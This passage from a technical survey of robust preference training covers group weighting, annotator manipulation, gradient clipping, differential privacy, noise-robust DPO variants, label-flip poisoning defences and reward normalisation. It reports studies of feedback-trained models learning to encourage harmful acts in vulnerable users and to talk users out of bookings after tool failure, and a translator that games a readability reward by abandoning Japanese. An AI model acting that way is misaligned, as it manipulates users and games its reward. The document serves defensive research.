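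A milder target reduces the effective sample far less. If B makes up 20% of the people the model is meant to serve, matching that share takes weights of 0.89 and 2, and the effective sample is still 900. Equal shares give a small group more influence than its numbers would justify. Choosing them is a decision about whom to favour, not a correction of an error, but it can be reasonable when the group's members have more at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

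These weights adjust only for the amount of data. Two groups of the same size get the same weight, even if one group's preferences are much harder for the model to learn.

### Putting the worst-served group first

Worst-group methods adjust the weights during training, in favour of whichever group the model currently serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

the lowest expected reward of any group − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

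Chakraborty and colleagues' method doesn't need group labels. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best fits that user's choices, retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats. In their experiments, this sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. PPO then trains the policy, using at each step the reward model of the group with the lowest reward.

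In one experiment, GPT-4 preferred the MaxMin-RLHF model's answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time when judging by one group's tastes and 60% by the other's. A single reward model trained on a ten-to-one mixture led to 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used equal amounts of data from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even mixture, which led to 56% and 52%. Compared with that, MaxMin-RLHF mostly improved results for one group, and the test had only 50 prompts. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes such training unstable and that the extra reward models make it expensive.

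Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. (Their method shares the abbreviation GRPO with group relative policy optimization but is unrelated to it.) They choose the policy that minimises the highest average DPO loss of any group. During training, each group has a share α of the total weight, and α grows when the group's loss is high. Each update is then multiplied by

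α × (all pairs / the group's pairs)

With 900 pairs from A, 100 from B and α at one half for each group, the weights are the familiar 0.56 for A and 5 for B. If B's loss stays higher and its α rises to 0.8, the weights become 0.22 and 8, so one pair from B counts 36 times as much as one from A.

Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Over five runs, it lowered the loss for the worst-served country and raised the lowest accuracy. The model started out worse at ordering the answers of two countries, which the researchers attribute to the base model rather than to later training. Weighting by group size alone would therefore probably not have been enough. However, their method puts the group's identity in the prompt, so the model could learn a different answer for each country. This means the test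 doesn't show how well the method finds one answer for people who disagree. The researchers also say that the method helps little when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that it can lower average performance.

A more serious problem is that a group's loss can be high because its labels are bad. If a group's members choose the same response 95% of the time, the average loss on their pairs can fall to about 0.20. If they choose at random, it can't fall below 0.69 unless the model memorises their labels. A worst-group rule would keep moving weight to the group that chose at random because its loss would stay high however long the model trained.

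Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, measured a related effect with several reward signals instead of groups of people. When they made one signal noisy, a rule that considered only the lowest score gave that signal 2.1 times an equal share of the weight. A softer rule, which also counted the other low scores, gave it 1.2 times. Deliberate attacks could be worse than noise. MaxMin-RLHF sorts users by their choices, so coordinated accounts might form their own group, and the objective treats a group of 20 the same as a group of 20,000.

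### Answering in proportion

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to rules that always choose one winner. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, maximising reward without a KL penalty produces the first answer every time, and a shift of two points produces the second every time. They want the model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first.

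Pairwise comparisons don't reveal exactly how many people rank an answer first, but they do set an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is the blunt answer prefers it in every comparison, so their number can't exceed its worst result. Call this worst result u. The method gives each answer a probability of

u / (the sum of u over all answers)

In the medical example, u is 0.6 for the blunt answer, 0.4 for the balanced one and 0 for the refusal, so the probabilities match the two groups exactly. With more answers, the match is usually less close.

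Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The film it recommended beat a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. But every film received at least 49% of its fair share of recommendations, while standard training gave some films none. When a group misreported its preferences, its favourite film's probability of being recommended rose on average by 6 percentage points under standard training and by less than 0.1 points under a version of the rule that slightly favoured popular films. The guarantee is much weaker than this result, since it only prevents a group with a share w of the annotators from pushing its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 55% for a group of 10%.

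The results with a language model were less clear. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to reflect simulated preferences about expertise and style. For expertise, the least well-represented group received 14% of its fair share, compared with 13% under DPO. For style, it received 50%, compared with 38% under DPO.

Proportional answers make sense for matters of taste, and perhaps for contested political questions, but much less for facts or safety. If 2% of annotators reward dangerous advice, a perfectly proportional model gives that advice to one user in fifty.

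### Annotators who misreport on purpose

Once feedback decides between groups, people have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the medical example, the sixty people who want the blunt answer can get it under standard training by pretending to like the balanced answer less than the refusal. Just over a third of them need to do this to bring the balanced answer's average below 60%, at which point the blunt answer wins.

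Worst-group rules reward exaggeration too. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two annotators and two responses. The first annotator values response a at 0.5 and response b at 0.75, while the second values them at 0.5 and 0.375. MaxMin-RLHF picks a because its lowest value is 0.5, compared with 0.375 for b. If the first annotator falsely claims that a is worth nothing, the rule switches to b, so the first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.125.

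A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others report. The paper proves that, with k annotators, such a rule delivers at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit in the worst case, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule with a definite winner must either follow one fixed voter's choice or choose between two fixed options.

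The paper's alternative reduces the incentive to lie without eliminating it. It fits a separate reward function to each annotator, takes the median of each parameter, and then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the uncertainty allows. The limit on what an annotator can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of labels per annotator, so a hundred times as many labels cut it tenfold. These guarantees are theoretical and assume that rewards are simple weighted sums of known features, which is not true of a language model's rewards.

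The median also disadvantages small groups. If 90% of annotators lean one way on some feature, the median falls on that side too, however strongly the others feel. Because the method needs many labels from each person, a tight per-annotator cap would weaken it.

### Separate treatment and the vulnerable two per cent

A developer can avoid compromising between groups by training a separate model for each one, or by telling a single model which group it is serving. People then get answers that suit them, but each group's preferences have to be learned from less data, and other groups' feedback no longer limits how far one group can push the model.

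In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model can learn to treat groups differently without anyone asking it to. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and some wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs. Most of the users disliked encouragement, but the other 2% rewarded it, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

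The model learned to encourage the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so other cues were enough. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

It isn't clear that weighting or capping would have prevented this. The vulnerable users already gave only a small share of the feedback, and in reality they would be many separate people, each well within a cap. Feedback from the other 98% didn't counteract theirs because it taught the model how to treat people like the ones who gave it. A backdoor survives training on clean data for the same reason. Worst-group optimization could make the problem worse if it used clicks to measure how well the model serves people, since it would count vulnerable users as underserved until the chatbot flattered them.

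Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot booked travel and the booking tool failed. The model learned to talk users out of booking, instead of saying that the booking had succeeded as it did without the filter.

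The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the settings to tempt the model. Paid annotators pose less of this risk because a model usually can't tell who will judge its answer. A method that puts the annotator's group in the prompt, as Ramesh and colleagues' does, weakens that protection. Developers who use such a method should test the model's answers to each group separately, using prompts like those in training, and have someone other than the users judge them.

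### Where weighting and capping conflict

Suppose one annotator supplied 50 of group B's 100 pairs, which is 5% of all the data before weighting. Giving each of B's pairs a weight of 5 to make the groups equal raises this annotator's share to 250 out of 1,000, or 25%. The cap therefore has to come after the weighting, as with any other rebalancing.

Capping each annotator at 5% of the weighted total takes weight from the group the weights were meant to help. To hold the prolific annotator to 5% and still give B half of the total, the developer must lower the weight on that annotator's pairs to 1 and raise the weight on B's other 50 pairs to 9. The effective sample size then drops from 360 to 228, and anyone else in B who supplied six or more pairs exceeds the cap too. Under a 5% cap, no set of weights can give half of the total to a group with fewer than ten annotators.

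Giving a small group a large weight also makes it attractive to attackers. If group A has a weight of 0.56 and group B a weight of 5, a person who falsely claims to belong to B gets about nine times the influence of an honest member of A, and 20 poisoned pairs from B count as much as 100 unweighted pairs. Large weights are therefore safest when the developer has verified who belongs to each group.

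Recruiting more annotators from B would ease the conflict better than any choice of weights. If new annotators from B add 200 pairs, B's weight falls from 5 to 2 and the effective sample size rises from 360 to 900. The prolific annotator's share drops from 25% to about 8%, and a cap can then reduce it to 5% without much loss.

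## Limiting the pull of one example in the loss and the gradient

Caps and group weights determine how much each source or group counts in the data, but two preference pairs with equal weight can still move a model by very different amounts. A developer can limit how far one example moves the model by changing the loss, which turns a judgement into a gradient, or by shortening the gradient afterwards.

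### How hard one pair can push

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, write the DPO gradient of a single pair as

−β × ψ × v

Here v is the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one's. ψ is the scaling factor from the first section, which grows as the policy's ranking disagrees more with the label. It follows a logistic curve, so it never exceeds 1. A pair misranked by a margin of 30 pushes the policy only slightly harder than one misranked by 3, whereas under a squared loss it would push several times as hard.

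The logistic loss therefore limits part of the push, but v can still be long, and nothing in the formula limits the sum over many pairs that agree. In the earlier comparison, the hundred examples that agree add up to about 100 if every push has a length of 1, and so do the ten thousand unrelated ones. If the developer caps every push at 0.1, both totals fall to about 10, and the hundred still match the ten thousand. A limit on single examples helps only when the harmful examples push unusually hard.

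Lowering β doesn't help much either. Yang and colleagues point out in their work on attacks that a smaller β weakens the effect of each flipped label. But β multiplies the gradients of honest pairs too, so lowering it doesn't by itself change the balance between flipped and honest pairs.

### Clipping the batch, the example or the user

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold, without changing its direction. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a batch contains three examples with gradients of length 10, 1 and 1, all at right angles to each other. The two shorter gradients come from the same user.

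| Unit of clipping | Length of each push afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 10, 1, 1 |
| Whole batch | 0.99, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Each example | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each user | 1, 0.71, 0.71 |

Clipping the batch gradient is routine in language model training, and it prevents one abnormally large step from ruining the model. But it leaves the ratio at 10:1:1, so the first example still dominates the step, an advantage that per-example clipping removes.

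User clipping matters most when one person contributes a lot. If a user supplies 100 examples whose gradients all point the same way and each have length 1, per-example clipping leaves the total at 100, while user clipping cuts it to 1. User clipping works like a per-source cap applied to gradients, and an attacker can evade either by opening more accounts.

The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose the largest possible push from a pair is 1. A correctly labelled pair that the policy has already learned might push with 0.05, and a mislabelled one with 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 reduces the ratio from 19:1 to 10:1. A threshold of 0.05 makes them equal, but then pairs the model has yet to learn push no harder than those it already knows. The right threshold also changes during training. *DP-LAC* (2026), on training models with data that stay on users' devices, warns that a threshold fixed at the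 start can stop working as the data or the model changes.

Per-example clipping also takes a lot of memory and time. Developers usually split a large model's gradients across many processors to fit the model into memory, so no processor holds the complete gradient of one example. When Jiang and colleagues clipped each example's gradient and added noise, they had to keep a full copy of everything on each processor. A model with three billion parameters then needed more than 80 gigabytes per processor and took six times as long to train, and larger models ran out of memory.

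DPO allows a partial workaround. Multiplying a pair's loss by a number multiplies its gradient by the same number, and computing ψ takes no extra work. A developer could therefore cap ψ with almost no extra computation by scaling down the loss of any pair whose ψ exceeds the cap, though this would not limit the length of v.

### A guarantee about each user

Clipping limits what a user can do in one step, but small differences can grow over thousands of steps. Differential privacy limits a user's effect on the finished model. Researchers developed it to stop outsiders from working out what a person contributed to a dataset. If nobody can tell from the model what a user's feedback was, that feedback can't have changed the model much.

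Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply this to everything a user has labelled. For any two versions of one user's feedback, and any outcome of training, the guarantee is

P(outcome with version 1) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with version 2) + δ

The outcome could be the model endorsing a particular false claim. A smaller ε gives a stricter guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, set to 0.00001 in the experiments. The basic method averages each user's gradients, clips that average, combines the results across users and adds random noise. If 1,000 users take part in a step and the threshold is 1, each contributes at most 0.001 to the combined average. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether any one user's contribution was included.

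Suppose the model would endorse the false claim 1% of the time if a certain user gave honest feedback. With ε at 1, dishonest feedback from that user can raise this to at most 2.7%. With ε at 3, the limit is 20%. With ε at 8, the multiplier e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The guarantee also weakens quickly when users cooperate. If one person controls ten accounts, the multiplier becomes e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 even with ε at 1.

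Zhang and colleagues tested how much private training reduces quality on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 labels from each. With ε at 3, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from each privately trained model to the SFT model's less than half of the time, so the preference training made the summaries worse by this measure. With ε at 8, a two-billion-parameter model trained with their best method won 63% of comparisons, but at that ε the guarantee barely limits one user's influence. One user among 1,800 probably has far less influence than the worst case allows, but the experiment didn't include poisoned feedback, so it can't confirm this.

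The noise needed for the guarantee depends partly on how the labels are distributed among users. With ε at 3 and the same total number of labels, the method needed noise of 0.14 with five labels per user and 0.46 with fifty. A developer who already caps each user's examples would need less noise for the same guarantee.

The method drops outliers instead of clipping them. It always keeps a user whose average gradient is close to those of at least two thirds of the sampled users, and drops one whose average gradient is close to those of fewer than half. This reduces the noise, but it could exclude a minority whose tastes differ from everyone else's. The guarantee covers only labels, because Zhang and colleagues treat prompts and responses as public. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' poisoning attack also wrote the prompts, so a defence would need the stricter version that covers everything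 a user submits.

Protecting single labels takes much less from quality, but it's little use against a campaign. Jiang and colleagues add randomness only along v, because reversing a label changes the gradient in no other direction. With ε at 1, a model with three billion parameters ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO. (The standard method, which clips whole gradients and adds noise in every direction, managed only 55% even with ε at 16.)

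The method hides a label by sometimes pushing the wrong way. When ψ is 0.5 and ε is 1, the pair pushes with a force of 1.08, towards its label 73% of the time and away from it the other 27%. The average push towards the label is still 0.5. Across a thousand poisoned labels, the randomness largely cancels out, and the attack keeps its full average force.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several variants of DPO change the loss itself to try to allow for wrong labels. Preference datasets may contain over 20% wrong labels, according to *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025). Let q be the share of labels the developer believes are wrong, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation. The table shows what replaces ψ in each variant, with q at 0.1 where the variant uses it.

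| Loss | Replacement for ψ | Policy agrees with label | Policy undecided | Policy disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | ψ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Conservative DPO | ψ − q | −0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Robust DPO | ψ + q/(1 − 2q) | 0.18 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| Dr. DPO, before rescaling | ψ(1 − ψ) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − q. A pair's gradient falls to zero when the policy's confidence in the label reaches 1 − q, and reverses beyond that. This prevents overconfidence, but it barely reduces the gradient from a pair whose label the policy strongly contradicts. The method also uses the same q for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes an error rate that varies between examples, which would help against an attacker only if the estimated rate were high for the pairs the attacker chose.

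Robust DPO subtracts the effect that wrong labels should have on average:

loss = [(1 − q) × loss as labelled − q × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2q)

Robust DPO makes every pair push harder towards its label, even when the label is wrong. This can still work, as an example with ten pairs shows. All ten should teach the same preference, but one is mislabelled, and the policy is undecided. Under DPO, each pair pushes with a strength of 0.5, so the nine correct pairs contribute 4.5 and the wrong one subtracts 0.5, leaving 4, whereas ten correct labels would give 5. Under robust DPO, each pair pushes with 0.625. The wrong pair cancels one correct pair, and the remaining eight give 8 × 0.625 = 5.

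The correction relies on the errors being spread evenly. If an attacker reverses all ten labels, no correct ones remain to cancel them, and robust DPO increases the push in the wrong direction from 5 to 6.25, or to 12.5 with q at 0.3.

Dr. DPO, at least in the version in the table, multiplies each pair's pull by the probability that the policy already gives to its label. A pair whose label has a very low probability therefore has almost no pull, much as in KTO. This protects the model while most of its existing judgements are right. But if poisoned pairs are consistent with each other and shift the policy early on, the correctly labelled pairs that contradict them start to get low probabilities and lose their weight.

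A result in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) helps explain why these methods have trouble with attacks. If label flips are unrelated to the content of the responses, and the features describing the responses follow a bell curve, DPO still learns the right direction. Robust losses can then improve only the size and calibration of its scores. This fits Wu's finding that random errors shrink the gaps between scores long before they reverse the order. A targeted attacker, however, chooses labels to change the direction.

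### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do not assume that errors are random. Their attack and defence both use a property of log-linear policies, which score responses with a weighted sum of fixed features. For these policies, reversing the label on pair i shifts its DPO gradient by the same amount throughout training, βvᵢ, where vᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses.

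Before training begins, a developer can therefore calculate how much damage each flip could do by multiplying β by the length of vᵢ. The result is the same even if somebody has already reversed the label, because that changes the sign of vᵢ but not its length.

The developer picks K, the largest number of flips to guard against. Trim-K then deletes the K pairs with the highest potential damage. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the pair in position r of the ranking a weight of

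e^(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

With K at 48,000 and τ at 20,000, the top pair gets a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the top K gets 0.30, and the last pair in the top K gets almost 1. Pairs below the top K keep their full weight.

Both methods act on the pairs whose two responses differ most, without trying to detect which labels are wrong. Those pairs may be the ones a developer most needs, because *Value Drifts* found that preference training changes a model's values mainly when the paired answers express clearly different values.

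The guarantee for Trim-K compares the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data with the gradient on the full, clean data. With N pairs in total, the distance between them is at most

trimming bias + K × s / (N − K)

where s is the highest potential damage among the pairs that remain. The second term covers flips that survive the trimming, even if the attacker knows the rule and picks pairs just below the cutoff. The trimming bias is the change that deleting pairs would cause with no attack at all. Yang and colleagues show that it is at most

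(K × s + the sum of the K highest scores) / N

Suppose K is 100 and there are 1,000 pairs, of which the top 100 have a score of 1 and the others 0.2. The surviving flips can shift the gradient by at most 0.022, and the limit on the trimming bias is 0.12, for a total of 0.142. Without trimming, 100 flips could shift the gradient by at most 0.1.

The calculated limit on bias is never lower with trimming than without it, because it always includes the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, which is already the most bias an attacker could cause without trimming. Trimming helps only when the actual bias is well below its limit, for instance because the deleted pairs would have had much the same effect on training as the rest. A developer can't check this without clean labels. Yang and colleagues say that their limits can't be used to rank the methods.

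The guarantee also covers the finished model if training stays within a limited region where the loss curves enough in every relevant direction. The final parameters then stay within a fixed distance of the clean ones, however long training lasts. Penalizing movement away from the starting parameters adds curvature, which tightens this bound, but it also introduces its own bias.

### How trimming performs

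The main experiment used 160,000 preference pairs from Reddit, with 48,000 (30%) of the labels reversed. Yang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each resulting policy and one trained with DPO on clean labels, using 100 candidate responses per prompt. A lower divergence means the defence undid more of the attack, but the divergence doesn't measure the quality of the responses.

| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Targeted flips |
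|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

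Robust DPO, which assumes that flips are random and was given the true error rate, was easily the best against random flips. Against targeted flips, it and Dr. DPO ended up more than three times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did, so guarding against the wrong kind of error can leave a developer much worse off than doing nothing.

Trim-K's best result is less impressive than it looks because the attack in the middle column reversed exactly the pairs that Trim-K deletes. The 0.018 drop in performance therefore comes entirely from deleting 30% of the data. Deleting the same pairs from a clean dataset gives the same figure, while Soft-Trim-K lowers performance by only 0.007 on the clean dataset.

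In the targeted attack, the attacker chose flips that would together steer training towards a particular policy. Trim-K deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs, and about a quarter of the remaining labels were still wrong. It also deleted nearly 28,000 correctly labelled pairs, so Trim-K alone did worse than no defence.

Adding the penalty brought Trim-K down to 0.118, but two existing methods still did better. WDPO and KLDPO, both from 2025, target differences between the people who gave the feedback and the people the model will serve. WDPO penalises losses that are sensitive to small changes in the responses, and KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, the opposite of Dr. DPO. Their protection has about the same downside whether or not anyone attacks, since they scored 0.096 and 0.089 with clean labels.

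Yang and colleagues then repeated the targeted attack on three datasets, with 6,000 pairs from each. The resulting figures compare only two responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Labels reversed | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
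| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

When the attacker controls 30% of the labels, nearly all of the improvement comes from the penalty rather than trimming. At 5%, the penalty at least doubles the distance from the clean policy, so the defence does more harm than the attack. Most real attackers would control far less than 30%. An average distance could also miss a backdoor that appears only after a rare trigger, so these results provide little evidence about that threat.

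K is also hard to choose. If it is lower than the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer applies, and setting it too high throws away good data. In a test with 20% of the labels reversed, the team chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best K was zero in eight of nine runs, which means no trimming.

### From fixed features to a language model

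In the main experiment, a small frozen model turned each response into 384 numbers, and training adjusted only the 384 weights on them. When a developer trains a whole language model, reversing a label still shifts the gradient by βv, as Jiang and colleagues also show, but v changes as the model learns. A ranking from the start of training can therefore go out of date, and updating it requires computing the gradients of individual pairs, which takes as much computation here as it does for clipping. The loss also no longer has the simple shape that the guarantee for the finished model requires.

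Yang and colleagues began to test this with a network of eight hidden units, again on frozen features and with 30% of the labels reversed. DPO ended up 0.213 from the clean policy, and the penalty alone reduced that distance to 0.141. Adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115, or to 0.106 when the ranking was recalculated every 500 steps. Trimming helped more here than in the three-dataset test, but results from a network this small are weak evidence about a model with billions of parameters.

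Until somebody tests trimming at that scale, it may be safer to use the ranking to send the highest-scoring pairs to a second annotator. This would correct some of the flipped labels that could do the most damage, and the model could still learn from the correctly labeled pairs.

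## Combining several rewards so that none takes over

Limits on examples and gradients apply to one feedback signal at a time. In reinforcement learning, several rewards usually score the same response, and training uses a weighted sum of the scores.

A reward changes the model only when it scores some responses to a prompt higher than others, so its influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its scores vary. With Meta's weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for hearts, hearts would have the most influence despite their small weight if, among the responses to one prompt, their scores had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.1 for the other two rewards. The products would be 0.1 for hearts, 0.07 for helpfulness and 0.03 for safety.

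### Influence follows variance

GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalises the total. To show the effect of this, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) calculates each reward's correlation with the advantage. A correlation of 1 means the reward alone determines which responses training encourages, and a correlation near 0 means the reward has little effect.

Take two rewards, R₁ and R₂, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and let σ be the standard deviation of their sum. Subtracting a mean and dividing by σ doesn't change a correlation, so R₁ correlates with the advantage exactly as it does with the sum:

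correlation = (σ₁² + covariance of R₁ and R₂) / (σ₁ × σ)

If the rewards are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the formula simplifies to σ₁/σ. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is therefore 0.20, and the second's is 0.98.

Conflict between the rewards makes this worse. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, the covariance is −1.5 and σ is 4.8, so the first reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.10. Training then tends to lower the first reward, even though the developer gave it a positive weight.

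MO-GRPO changes the order. It normalises each reward within the group of responses and then adds the results:

A = the sum over rewards of (reward − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

Each term now has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of two uncorrelated terms has a standard deviation of √2, and each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. With K uncorrelated rewards, each correlation is 1/√K. In the example where the rewards conflict, both correlations are 0.59, so training no longer works against the first reward.

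Normalising each reward separately gives every reward model equal weight, so an objective measured by two models counts for more than an objective measured by one. Suppose a developer has three rewards, two of which are near-copies that measure politeness, while the third measures accuracy and is uncorrelated with them. After separate normalisation, each politeness reward has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, compared with 0.45 for the accuracy reward. Developers therefore need to merge near-duplicate rewards before normalising.

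### A Japanese translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o mini, which was not used in training, compared the results with the original model's translations.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
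| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually avoided Japanese altogether. It rewrote one sentence about working from home in simpler English instead of translating it, and the output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Readability was about 0.3 above the original model's average and accuracy about 0.1 below, so the simple sum of the two rewards was higher even though the translation was useless.

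The same thing happened with Chinese. The original Llama failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its answers, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, the failures dropped to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge rated the two methods almost equally. A developer who knows about an exploit can fix the reward directly, so separate normalisation is more useful against exploits nobody has noticed yet.

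The evidence has some gaps. With Qwen, MO-GRPO barely changed either training score, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The judge must have responded to something neither reward measured. The problem was also milder in larger models. At seven billion parameters, for example, Qwen gained readability under GRPO without losing accuracy.

Giving rewards equal influence can also stall training. In another experiment, one reward model tended to favour long answers, and a second reward favoured answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's score on the first from 5.55 to 5.81 at the expense of the second. MO-GRPO left the first score almost unchanged, at 5.51. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer who wanted better answers would have paid for a training run without getting them.

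### Reward combinations that GRPO merges

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but to solve a different problem. Suppose two pass-or-fail rewards score two responses. GRPO gives the worse response an advantage of −0.71 and the better one 0.71, whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the earlier GRPO example.) But passing both tests when the other response passes neither is a clearer win than passing one more test. GDPO therefore gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the totals are 0 and 2, and keeps −0.71 and 0.71 for the smaller differences. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which preserves that two-to-one ratio and stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards.

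GDPO still misses some differences between responses. Suppose two of three responses pass only the first test and the third passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no push. With equal weights, GDPO gives no push either, because each response passes exactly one test and its two normalised scores cancel. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present this as a case where GDPO would do better.

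In tests on tool use, where a model has to call outside software in a set format, GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. These are averages over five runs. Using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, instead of GDPO, produced correct formatting 0% of the time.

GDPO applies the developer's weights after normalisation, but a weight can still have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn. The NVIDIA team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on maths with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a hard maths competition by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

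Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When the model received the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on the competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A chatbot developer could similarly give a friendliness reward only to responses that pass an accuracy or safety check. Friendliness could then never make up for failing the check, though this depends on the check being accurate.

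### When a reward has nothing left to teach

Normalising each reward separately gives it full influence as long as its scores differ at all. Once the model has learned to satisfy a reward, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses, where one reward is nearly learned and its scores vary by only 0.05 in either direction. Normalisation inflates this to 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real improvement on the other reward, and the wrong response ranks first because of noise.

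SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a reward whose scores have become nearly uniform loses weight. Adding SAW to GDPO produced modest gains on a tool-use benchmark, raising accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

The coefficient of variation doesn't separate useful variation from random variation. A broken grader that passes half of the responses at random has a coefficient of 1, while a working grader that passes 90% of them has a coefficient of 0.33. SAW would therefore give the broken grader three quarters of the weight.

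A fixed scale avoids some of this trouble because the divisor doesn't shrink as the model learns, so leftover noise stays small. Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used those values throughout training. This also prevented the translation exploit, though the results were slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. However, a fixed scale fits some subjects better than others. For example, the average readability of Llama's Japanese translations was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

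### Protecting the lowest score

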